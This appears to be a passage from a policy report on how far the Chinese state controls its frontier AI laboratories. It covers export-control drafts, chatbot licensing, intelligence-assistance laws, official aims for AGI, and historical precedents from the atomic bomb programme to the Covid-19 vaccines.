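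Washington had briefly gone further. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the US restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's most powerful models in June and later lifted the restrictions.

Comments on the Chinese draft closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not seem to have issued a final catalogue since. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. Meanwhile, the ministry has used separate rules, for goods with both civilian and military uses, to control robot exports. UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026) reports that from 29 December companies will need a licence to export certain walking and wheeled robots, along with software that includes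 systems for training robots' AI models.

Some laboratories changed their products before any rule was final. Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

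The draft may be only part of the explanation. It would not have stopped Alibaba from publishing, since open releases would get automatic licences, and a company that wants to sell access to its best model has commercial reasons to withhold the weights. Z.ai carried out security reviews of its GLM-5.3 model in August, two months before the draft. The companies also had real misuse to worry about. The security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Still, the timing suggests that a proposal alone can lead several large companies to act in the same way, which makes formal orders less necessary.

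### Permission to operate

A Chinese company needs the cyberspace regulator's approval before it offers a chatbot to the public in China. The rules date from August 2023 and apply to generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost any popular one. The company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms before the regulator registers the service.

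Much of the assessment is about content. Under the accompanying technical standard, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Another set of questions tests whether the model refuses when it should. Companies also have to sample their training data for illegal material. A laboratory that wants to launch on time therefore has to build the censor's requirements into the model during development.

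The regulator keeps its leverage after approving a service, because it can order the service to suspend operations or have its app removed from app stores. It had the ride-hailing company Didi's app removed in July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York against the regulator's wishes, and fined the company just over 8 billion yuan a year later. In September 2026 the regulator reportedly opened an inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even an inquiry that ends without a penalty puts pressure on a company, because the regulator can also shut down its service.

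This power covers services, not research. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory needs no approval to train a model of any size. The regulator can do serious harm to ByteDance and Alibaba, because hundreds of millions of people use Doubao and Qwen. It has less power over a laboratory that publishes weights and earns much of its money from foreign programmers. But the commerce ministry's export rules would apply when that laboratory published a model large enough to be covered. Together, the regulator and the ministry can monitor most of the ways a frontier model leaves a Chinese laboratory. The largest gap is foreign online access.

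### The duty to assist

Three laws require companies to help the security services, and foreign governments often cite them as proof that any Chinese company is an arm of the state.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Intelligence officers may request this help, and anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The Cybersecurity Law, also in force since 2017, requires network operators to give police and state security officers technical support in protecting national security and investigating crime. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must hand over data that these officers need for the same purposes, once the request has passed "strict approval procedures".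 The security services grant these approvals themselves and do not need a warrant from a judge.

The state could plausibly use these provisions to demand that a frontier laboratory hand over users' conversations or a copy of an unreleased model's weights, or that an engineer help get the model to do something the public version refuses. No public record shows that the state has made such a demand of an AI company, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the company would have to keep the request secret.

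Lawyers have argued about how far the duty goes since American officials began to cite it against Huawei, the telecoms and chip company. Huawei's lawyers replied that the law did not authorise the government to make the company plant back doors in its equipment, citing the words "in accordance with the law" and a clause protecting the legitimate interests of organisations. Critics answered that a Chinese company cannot realistically take the security services to court over a request. Both can be right, because the text has limits but a company would find it hard to enforce them.

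All three laws cover only help with a particular task, such as an investigation or an intelligence operation. None of them lets an official appoint a laboratory's managers, choose its next training run or merge it with a competitor. The security services could copy a laboratory's best model without gaining authority over how the laboratory makes the next one, except in wartime, when other laws allow the state to requisition property.

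A narrower rule may already be giving the state useful information. Since September 2021, companies have had to report security flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. AI models are now good at finding such flaws. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. If those organisations also sell the systems as products, they would have to report the flaws, and a private laboratory's findings could reach the ministry within days without anyone ordering the laboratory to share them.

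The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, gives private companies some protection from the state. It promises them equal treatment, protects their property and their right to run their own business, and requires officials who expropriate property to follow legal procedures and pay fair compensation. But it also calls on private companies to uphold the party's leadership, and it does not override the security laws, so a founder could not use it to refuse an intelligence request.

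The law would be more useful against a seizure of the company, though mainly for political reasons. Beijing passed it to reassure entrepreneurs after several years of harsh regulation. If the state took over the country's most admired start-up soon afterwards, every other founder would conclude that the promise was unreliable. The law also encourages capable private companies to lead major national research projects, which lets officials bring a laboratory into state work while its owners stay in charge.

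### Present practice on the ladder

Together these powers take the state a little further up the ladder of control than the travel curbs do, mostly on the second rung, custody of people and weights. The interim registration does not meet that rung's test for weights, because a company only has to notify the ministry and does not need its permission. The final catalogue would meet the test for models above the thresholds, but automatic licences would make permission a formality for open releases until officials decided otherwise.

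On the third rung, compute, none of the four powers lets an official take chips away from a laboratory. The draft controls exports of chip designs and of technology for large clusters, but not the clusters that companies run in China. State shareholders with data centres could offer DeepSeek more or less capacity, as any supplier could.

The evidence is most ambiguous for the fourth rung, state direction of research. The content rules influence how laboratories train their models, and Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' hacking abilities as the government was preparing to restrict them. In both cases officials limited what a model may do and left the companies to decide what to build. Ordering a company to build something, such as a Chinese equivalent of Mythos for the security services, would be a different kind of power. Chinese companies are already trying to develop such models,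 according to AsiaOne, so officials may not need to order one. On the top rung, the state owns 5% of DeepSeek, far from a controlling stake, and has not put any official in charge of several laboratories.

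## Does the party leadership want AGI, or widespread use of AI?

The Chinese state can influence what a private laboratory builds, but there is no public sign that it has ordered one to build a particular model. Its orders in a crisis would depend largely on what its leaders already value, since governments in a hurry tend to speed up existing plans. China's leaders have set out their aims for AI in a series of documents since 2017, which mention AGI rarely and briefly. They give much more space to chips and to the use of AI in factories, hospitals and government offices.

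The wording of these documents matters mainly because it affects what officials do. Ministries and provinces compete to show that they are carrying out the centre's wishes, so a target or deadline quickly produces activity. A phrase with neither allows officials to work on a subject but also lets them do very little.

### AGI in the documents

The State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's goal was for China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, according to the summary in the ChinAI Archive. One line of the plan concerns research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, treats this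 line as the start of a national pursuit of AGI.

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is ambiguous. It can mean AGI in the American sense, or general-purpose AI that handles many tasks rather than one, such as recognising faces. In 2017 the line containing the term committed the science ministry, at most, to funding some theoretical research.

The Politburo first used the term AGI (通用人工智能) in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when it stressed developing AGI and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk traced how officials interpreted the term. A couple of months later, an opinion piece in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and described AGI as AI that can do several kinds of task and is still in its "early stages". The industry ministry then made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The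 projects the ministry described would set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The term does not appear in the official account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, but it returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by a project on Chinese legal reform, the government promises to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates the same words as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", so at least the state news agency was willing for foreigners to read it as AGI.

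Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's close reading, found the plan's wording on AGI deliberately cautious, because the phrase "exploring pathways" does not imply a near date for AGI or confidence in any one route to it.

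The clause has no budget, deadline or responsible ministry. In the same plan, the government commits itself to about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 advanced 5G base stations, and an official who misses those targets will have to explain why. The clause calls only for exploring, so it sets no target to miss. The plan has one firmer phrase, in a box on brain science, where researchers are to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", but that goal also has no date and shares an entry with research on brain diseases.

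### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Xi Jinping told the April 2025 study session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that officials must ensure its "safety, reliability, and controllability", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET. At these sessions, an expert lectures the leadership and then Xi speaks. This one was only the second on AI, after one in 2018.

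Xi instructed regulators to speed up laws and ethical rules, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The five-year plan repeats this almost word for word and extends it to the whole life of an AI system. The only risks it names in that passage are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Laboratories would expect more security assessments from the passage, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

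Xi also used "controllable" in a second sense in the same speech. He wanted AI software and hardware to be "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), which in party usage means that China can make and maintain them without depending on foreigners. The other sense concerns how AI behaves. Officials could therefore use the same term while responding quite differently to a loss of American chips and to an accident with a model.

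The leadership does not seem to regard AI mainly as a danger to its rule. In November 2025 the Politburo held another session, on controlling the internet. CSET's introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* says Xi appeared to view AI as more of a help than a threat to the party's control online. That view would give the leadership a reason to spread AI widely.

### The new whole-nation system

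The party uses the term "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制) for concentrating state, academic and company resources on a chosen technology. Xi told the April 2025 session to "give full play to" this system's advantages in AI. In the same speech he said AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications" and the innovation system should be "led by enterprises". He was asking for both national mobilisation and company leadership, which are compatible if the state supplies chips, data and money and companies build the systems.

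The five-year plan is more specific about where the system applies. Its strongest language, a promise of "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs, covers chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on that list. AI appears in the next passage, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, as a frontier where China should strengthen its research. The first AI tasks listed there are high-performance chips and the basic software to run them. If the leaders used their existing plans in an emergency, they would apply the state's full power to semiconductors first.

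Xi returned to the theme on 9 February 2026, when he visited an information-technology park in Beijing. Xinhua's *Xi stresses sci-tech self-reliance in building modern socialist country* (2026) reported that he urged officials to "concentrate strength for major undertakings" and pool the best resources to secure breakthroughs. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that he also used the whole-nation formula at a study session. Both times he was speaking about science and technology in general. He signalled to officials which method he prefers but did not assign anyone an AGI project.

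Two days after the park visit, Premier Li Qiang led a State Council study session on AI. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026), he asked for large-scale commercial use, better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, and early planning for new technical routes. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, briefed the ministers, and Ding Xuexiang, director of the Central Science and Technology Commission, attended. The session was a suitable occasion to announce a central project, but the published account does not mention one.

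The plan does contain some starting points for a future project. Officials will study whether "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" are feasible and set up a "task-oriented" way of organising algorithm research across fields. The plan also counts leading technology companies among the country's "national strategic science and technology forces", together with national laboratories and research universities. But companies that lead state projects are to get more say over the technical route, partners and funding.

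In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, Ben Murphy of CSET traces this to an old problem. Chinese discoveries come disproportionately from state universities and institutes, and companies are slow to turn them into products. A planner who agreed would hesitate to move frontier AI from companies to a state institute.

### Is AGI already central to strategy?

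Johnson argues that China's leadership treats breakthroughs in general models and the spread of AI through the economy as two parts of one strategy, and that people who see China as interested only in practical uses have misread it. In his account, breakthroughs give China control of the technology, and widespread use earns money and political support. Within the whole-nation system, the state builds computing centres and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products.

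Johnson's main evidence is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025 with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It committed ministries and provinces to putting AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and administration. Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a New York Times report, wrote in September 2026 that the government wants AI tools and agents to reach 90% of Chinese society by 2030 but has not said how it will measure this. Johnson concludes that the plan made "applied AGI" a benchmark of national modernisation.

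The passages Johnson quotes from the August 2025 plan do not show that AGI was an explicit goal. They concern scientific models, AI agents and "AI-native enterprises", which Johnson himself describes as "AGI-adjacent". If AI Safety in China and Trivium China are right that the March 2026 plan was the first major national policy document in years, or ever, to use the term "AGI", it cannot have been an explicit goal of the August 2025 plan. Johnson also quotes the Chinese term for AGI from the 2017 plan, but then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it.

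His evidence on local governments is stronger. The city of Beijing backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with the support of the science and education ministries. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", a phrase very close to the one that entered the national plan three years later. An idea can therefore move from city to national policy within a few years. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan and offered subsidies. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme divided into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. That list includes robots and scientific software, which shows how loosely officials use the term "AGI".

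Other writers reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They wrote that most of the influential policy advisers think current methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also found no sign of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

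In early 2025 ChinaTalk presented the question as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged that the sceptic had the better case. The believer's best evidence came from companies. Liang Wenfeng had said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, had called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. The sceptic replied that not everyone in the industry was so enthusiastic and that ambition alone would not sway investors. In its conclusion, ChinaTalk distinguished the founders who dream of AGI from the policymakers who put practical gains first. Johnson blurs that distinction by citing a remark from Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty, as a sign of what the party-state now thinks.

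### Where the money goes

State spending supports the sceptics' view, though some of their figures are old. The "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan had about US$300 million, according to ChinaTalk's sceptic, and funded dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about US$140 billion) over five years. Its chairman called large models a pillar of national security and named computing centres as a priority. But the money also covers robots, low-flying aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials, and state banks rarely take the kind of risk that a long-term bet on AGI would require.

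Enikos reports that economists estimate state-guided investment funds put more than US$184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than US$8 billion a year. Private investors in the United States put US$285 billion into AI in 2025 alone. China's government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more that year, so the total is growing quickly, but the money is still spread across many kinds of companies in many places.

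The largest Chinese investment openly tied to AGI comes from a private company, Alibaba. In early 2025 it committed more than 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, exceeding its capital spending over the previous ten years, and its chief executive described AGI as the ultimate goal.

ChinaTalk's sceptic also argued that Chinese start-ups were too poor to make a serious attempt at AGI, since none of the major ones was worth more than US$3.3 billion and DeepSeek was worth US$10 billion at most. That argument no longer holds, because DeepSeek alone is now worth more than US$80 billion. But most of the money in its two funding rounds was private. There is much stronger evidence than in early 2025 that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but little more evidence that the state is running the effort.

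ChinaTalk named two developments that would change its verdict. One was a new tone in official statements, and the single clause in the five-year plan is a small step in that direction. The other was a radical concentration of resources, which has not visibly happened. A secret project would not appear in a published plan, but it would need chips and engineers now at a handful of well-known companies, and competitors would probably notice if the chips and engineers disappeared.

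The documents and budgets suggest that the leadership wants AI in wide use, on Chinese chips, and is spending little to keep the option of AGI open. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise interprets the plan as favouring broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. A crisis could immediately speed up both AI adoption and the move to Chinese chips, because ministries already have orders and money for them. A single AGI project would first require the leaders to change their minds about how near and how decisive AGI is.

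### The cycle of control and growth

The leaders' priorities have also changed with their confidence. Across the four periods that Singer and Sheehan distinguish, leaders relaxed the rules and used technology to drive growth when China looked weak, and reasserted control when it looked strong.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Subsidies and investment, few rules |
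| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in places | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Investigations, record fines, rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules, more weight for economic planners |
| Since early 2025 | Close to the frontier again | Weak | More control of people and data, strong support for AI use |

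In the first period, Chinese companies' share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, more than American companies received. Cities competed to attract AI companies with research parks and subsidies. The science ministry led policy, and the internet regulator, the CAC, played only a minor part.

Investors still remember the second period as the crackdown. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, days before trading was due to start. The following year the competition authority fined Alibaba US$2.8 billion for abusing its market power, and the CAC took action against Didi. State bodies took board seats at some technology companies, and the government nearly destroyed the private tutoring industry. Singer and Sheehan think leaders felt able to do this because Chinese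 companies dominated facial recognition and the economy was recovering strongly from the pandemic.

Even then the state did not take over Ant, Alibaba or Didi. They kept their shareholders and went on competing, under stricter supervision and with less ambition. Beijing wanted obedience, and fines and blocked listings were enough to get it. The crackdown therefore shows how harshly the government can treat a private company, but it is a poor precedent for a merger or a state-run project.

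It also shows that official favour does little to protect a founder. ChinaTalk's sceptic recalls that in 2013 the premier invited Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, to exclusive meetings and praised the jobs he had created. Liang Wenfeng had similar meetings with Xi and Premier Li in early 2025.

ChatGPT ended that confidence. In April 2023 the CAC proposed rules that would have required generative AI companies to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. Fear about the American chip controls of October 2022 added to the pressure to relax the rules. The final version in July was much milder, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second of its seven signatories. A Chinese legal scholar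 summed up the mood with a phrase often used in party circles: failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

### Would a crisis loosen control?

If the pattern holds, a crisis that makes Chinese leaders think they are behind could lead them to loosen control of the laboratories. Officials might approve chatbots faster, drop demanding content tests or let companies raise money more freely, as they did in 2023. An American breakthrough would then help Chinese founders at first, because the government would need them more.

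The cycle is weak evidence for such a prediction because Singer and Sheehan have only one full turn of it to work from. They also write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but in their first period the economy was growing at about 6.5% while China was behind in technology and the rules were light. Confidence about technology explains the three completed periods better than growth does. The crackdown also had other causes, including Xi's campaign against inequality and the party's centenary in 2021.

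The pattern also concerns rules more than resources. The 2017 plan that began the first relaxed period was a national mobilisation, and the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, in the middle of a relaxed period. Leaders who felt China was behind removed obstacles for companies while increasing central control over research. A future crisis could likewise lead them to loosen content rules and allocate chips centrally, which would leave a laboratory with less censorship but also less independence.

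The tightening in 2026 partly fits the cycle. Chinese models were strong, and officials extended travel-approval requirements to families and drafted export controls on the best models. At home, though, the five-year plan gave companies more autonomy, and the draft controls made licences for open releases automatic. Regulators in 2020–2022 had targeted companies' market power and what their users saw, whereas in 2026 they mostly tried to keep technology and people from leaving the country.

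Confidence does not fully explain the new controls either, because the reported worry about Mythos suggests that the government felt strong overall but behind in one dangerous ability when it tightened them. In DigiChina's collection, Angela Huyue Zhang offers another explanation, "trigger-based regulation", a term in the five-year plan. Under this approach, officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. If she is right, visible danger can lead to tighter control whatever the leaders think of China's place in the race. A crisis that made Beijing feel both behind and in danger would then give it reason to allow laboratories more freedom to catch up, but also to tighten control over their staff, their weights and who may use their models.

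## Has a security crisis made China centralise a technology before?

China has put a technology under a single command in response to a foreign threat at least once, when it built the atomic bomb. Officials and state historians still cite that effort as the model for the whole-nation system. President Reagan's planned missile shield, the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the Covid-19 pandemic each later brought money and political attention to a technology, but the state did not merge the organisations doing the work.

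### The atomic bomb, 1955–1967

In September 1954 Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island off the south-east coast held by Nationalist forces from Taiwan. The United States backed the Nationalists and threatened China with nuclear attack, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives. The *China Nuclear Overview* by NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, also traces China's nuclear weapons programme to what Beijing called "nuclear blackmail".

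Mao had wanted the bomb for some time before the American threat made it urgent. In early 1950 Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet test, which Shen and Xia think strengthened his resolve to have a Chinese bomb. In October 1954 he asked Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, for help. Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on economic growth and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor. Prospectors had also recently found promising uranium deposits in Liaoning and Guangxi.

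The party's top leaders approved the nuclear programme on 15 January 1955. That July they put three senior men in charge of it, and in 1956 they created a nuclear ministry, renamed the Second Ministry of Machine Building in 1958. By the end of 1956 the ministry had the main say over the country's leading physics institute, which it shared with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These dates come from *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025), a study by a historian at the academy. The state already employed the physicists, so it didn't have to take over a private company.

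At first China relied heavily on Soviet help. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised equipment for enriching uranium and a teaching model of a bomb, with blueprints. A former vice-minister said more than 1,000 Soviet specialists worked in China's nuclear ministry, though Russian sources put the number at 640. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes Chinese guidelines from July 1958 that gave nuclear weapons absolute priority: "Any other projects for our country's reconstruction will have to take second place."

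In practice, making atomic research a national priority first led officials to scatter it among local projects. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation, was beginning, and a slogan urged everyone to take up atomic science. The Academy of Sciences opened branch institutes in cities such as Xi'an, Wuhan and Guangzhou. In 1961 and 1962 officials had to move the research back into a few main institutes.

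#### The Soviet withdrawal

Khrushchev began to withdraw Soviet nuclear help after Mao shelled Jinmen again in 1958 without consulting him. In June 1959 Moscow broke its promise to supply the teaching model, and by August 1960 its last nuclear advisers had left. Many Chinese projects stalled because equipment had not arrived or designs were incomplete. China was also suffering a famine.

The leadership responded by narrowing the programme. The ministry had been building production lines for two bomb materials, enriched uranium and plutonium. It suspended construction of the plutonium line, though research continued, and concentrated people and materials on uranium. It also shelved the nuclear submarine project until 1965.

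Then it began taking people and buildings from other parts of the state. On 16 July 1961, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) issued an order listing what each organisation had to give up. The officials and scientists had to be in place before October.

| Who gave | What the nuclear ministry received |
|---|---|
| Various employers, through the party's personnel office | 86 leading scientists and engineers, 14 factory and mine directors and party secretaries, 78 other officials |
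| Two other ministries | A technical school each |
| Coal ministry | An experienced mine-shaft team |
| First Ministry of Machine Building | Several equipment and instrument factories |
| Health ministry | About 20 medical researchers and 30 physicians, and the use of a Beijing hospital |
| Trade-union federation | A large sanatorium |

This consolidation order is short and specific, and it names the organisation that must comply. No comparable document about AI companies is public.

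#### The Central Special Committee

In 1962 the nuclear ministry proposed to test a bomb within two years. On 3 November Mao approved the plan for a high-level committee to oversee the work, and the party formally created the committee on 14 December, according to *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (Jiang, 2025). Chen records that Premier Zhou Enlai chaired the committee's second meeting on 29 November, so it began work before the party formally created it.

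The Central Special Committee had 15 members: Zhou, seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. It could move people, materials and money between ministries, and it checked whether each ministry had met its deadlines. Jiang counts 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities that worked on the bomb.

The committee ran no laboratories. Chen describes it as rather insubstantial compared with the research institutes, but able to lead the effort because its members could give orders to everyone involved. The factories mostly stayed with their own ministries. Missile work stayed in a separate academy under the defence ministry, and in July 1961 officials had set up groups to coordinate it and the nuclear ministry with the Academy of Sciences. So even in the strongest Chinese precedent, a single command directed many organisations, with a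 great deal of compulsory lending between them, rather than merging them into one laboratory.

Between 1959 and July 1965 the Institute of Atomic Energy, China's main nuclear research centre, transferred 914 scientific and technical staff to other parts of the programme. In early 1960 it had 1,884 such staff with a higher education.

Zhou supervised the final preparations himself. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from a book by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, describes a special telephone line between Zhou's office and the test site. Zhou ordered that only eight people should know the date of the test.

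China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967. The interval of two years and eight months was the shortest of any nuclear power, compared with four years for the Soviet Union and more than seven for the United States. The committee then turned mainly to missiles and satellites.

Jiang, a former party official at a state nuclear plant, credits the whole-nation system for the bomb and recommends reviving the committee for today's advanced weapons. His account should be read with some caution. He writes that China's bomb cost far less than the American and Soviet ones but gives no Chinese figure. He praises workers for never haggling over orders, but physicists in 1961 had no other employer to go to. Shen and Xia show that Soviet help had already given China the basis of a full nuclear industry by the time that help ended.

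Chen, who also admires the system, records that work on nuclear power stations, medicine and agriculture stopped or shrank while the weapons had priority. This drawback is easier to verify. A comparable AI project would mean giving up much more, because Chinese AI companies already have customers.

The timing is also a reason to doubt that a takeover would be quick. The committee came nearly eight years after the decision to build a bomb and more than two years after the Soviet advisers left. By then the ministry had a date for the test and needed other ministries to deliver on time. The leaders had taken smaller steps during the worst moments of the crisis, and they created the committee, their strongest instrument, when success was close.

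### The 863 Programme, 1986

The next large programme grew partly out of criticism of the first. On 3 March 1986 four veteran weapons and space scientists, including Wang Ganchang, one of the physicists who had moved to the nuclear weapons institute, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. According to RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009), they warned that decades of military priorities had crippled civilian science and that China would fall behind unless it joined a new technological revolution. Deng wrote on the letter that officials should act at once.

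The foreign stimulus was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's March 1983 plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Chinese scientists expected it to advance American computing, lasers and materials as well as weapons. But Reagan had announced it three years before the letter, so it was more a worry about the future than a crisis. It threatened China with slow decline and didn't require Beijing to act immediately.

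The government launched the programme in November 1986 and later named it 863, after the year and month of the letter. It covered seven fields, from biology to new energy, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*. The science commission managed five of them, and the commission for defence science managed space and lasers. Panels of experts chose the projects and divided the money among institutes and universities, which kept their own managers.

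The 863 Program also had modest funding. *Program 863*, an encyclopedia entry, puts state funding at around 11 billion yuan over three five-year plans. DeepSeek raised more than four times as much in its first outside round in June 2026, though prices have risen a great deal since the 1980s.

The programme lasted 30 years, until the government folded it into the National Key R&D Programme in 2016. The entry lists the Loongson processors, the Tianhe supercomputers and the Shenzhou spacecraft among its products. The spacecraft is a debatable example because, although research under 863 contributed to it, the leadership approved crewed spaceflight in September 1992 as a separate project with its own command and a definite goal. It did not leave the work to 863, which spread grants over seven fields.

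The 863 programme shows that a national programme does not have to involve state control. Chinese leaders can respond to a foreign advance by funding many groups to keep up with it. The dozens of small research projects that followed the 2017 AI plan fit this pattern.

### Weapons after the Belgrade bombing, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had hit the wrong building, but few people in Beijing believed this.

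The South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call* (2024) describes the strike as a catalyst for military modernisation. The newspaper reported at the time that the weapons NATO used in Yugoslavia had convinced the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, that it must spend more on weapons research and assign more talented people to it.

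The same report shows that the change had begun before the bombing. American cruise missiles and stealth bombers in the Gulf War of 1991 had led the army to hold emergency study sessions aimed at catching up within two decades. By 1995 Chinese military writers were using the term *shashoujian*, or "assassin's mace", for weapons that might let a weaker force surprise a stronger one. The bombing gave people who already wanted such weapons a much stronger argument for them.

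The published defence budget shows no sudden jump. It rose from about 93 billion yuan in 1998 to 108 billion in 1999 (up 15%), 121 billion in 2000 (up 12%) and 144 billion in 2001 (up 19%). Growth slowed in the year after the bombing and sped up only in 2001. This is weak evidence against a new weapons effort, since China kept much of its spending on weapons research and foreign arms outside the published budget.

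#### The "995" programme

Some writers on the Chinese armed forces say the leadership set up a secret programme in May 1999 to speed up the development of advanced weapons, named "995" after the year and month, following the pattern of 863. The claim appears in foreign studies of China's defence industry and on Chinese military websites, and much of it is based on memoirs, biographies and passing references by people in the industry. No founding decision, budget or official list of projects is public.

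There is good evidence that the bombing alarmed the leadership and that weapons research gained money and priority over the following years. It is plausible that officials grouped some projects under a special label, since they had done this before and secrecy would explain the lack of documents. The weakest claim is that one programme produced the missiles and aircraft China unveiled in the next 15 years. Military budgets were growing fast anyway, and many of those weapons would probably have appeared without such a programme.

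Even if "995" existed as its believers describe, it would not show that Beijing merged the weapons industry, which the state already owned. On 1 July 1999, less than eight weeks after the embassy bombing, the government split its five large arms corporations into ten so that they would compete with one another. Officials had planned this reform before the bombing and went ahead with it afterwards. They evidently thought that more money and some competition would produce better weapons than another round of central command.

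### Covid-19 vaccines, 2020

Covid-19 was a more immediate emergency than Reagan's missile shield or the Belgrade bombing. The government sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and a joint body under the State Council, led by the health ministry, coordinated the national response. Its research group created a special team for vaccines. Xi Jinping visited the Academy of Military Medical Sciences in Beijing on 2 March and urged researchers there and elsewhere to speed up.

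The vaccine team backed five technical routes at the same time:

- inactivated vaccines, which contain the killed virus;
- vaccines made from a protein of the virus;
- vaccines that carry viral genes inside a harmless adenovirus;
- vaccines that use a weakened influenza virus as the carrier;
- nucleic-acid vaccines, the group that includes mRNA.

China chose several routes to a vaccine because nobody knew which would work, and it gave them to very different organisations. Sinopharm, owned by the central government, developed two inactivated vaccines. Sinovac, a private company listed on Nasdaq, developed another. CanSino, also private, worked on the adenovirus vaccine with the military academy. Zhifei, a private company in Chongqing, made a protein vaccine with an institute of the Academy of Sciences.

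The state was closely involved in this work but did not take over the companies. Regulators reviewed data as it came in, and officials helped factories get land and permits. In the summer of 2020 the government allowed emergency use before large trials had finished. It became the only buyer of vaccines for the population, and in 2022 the health-insurance administration said that about 3.2 billion doses had cost more than 120 billion yuan.

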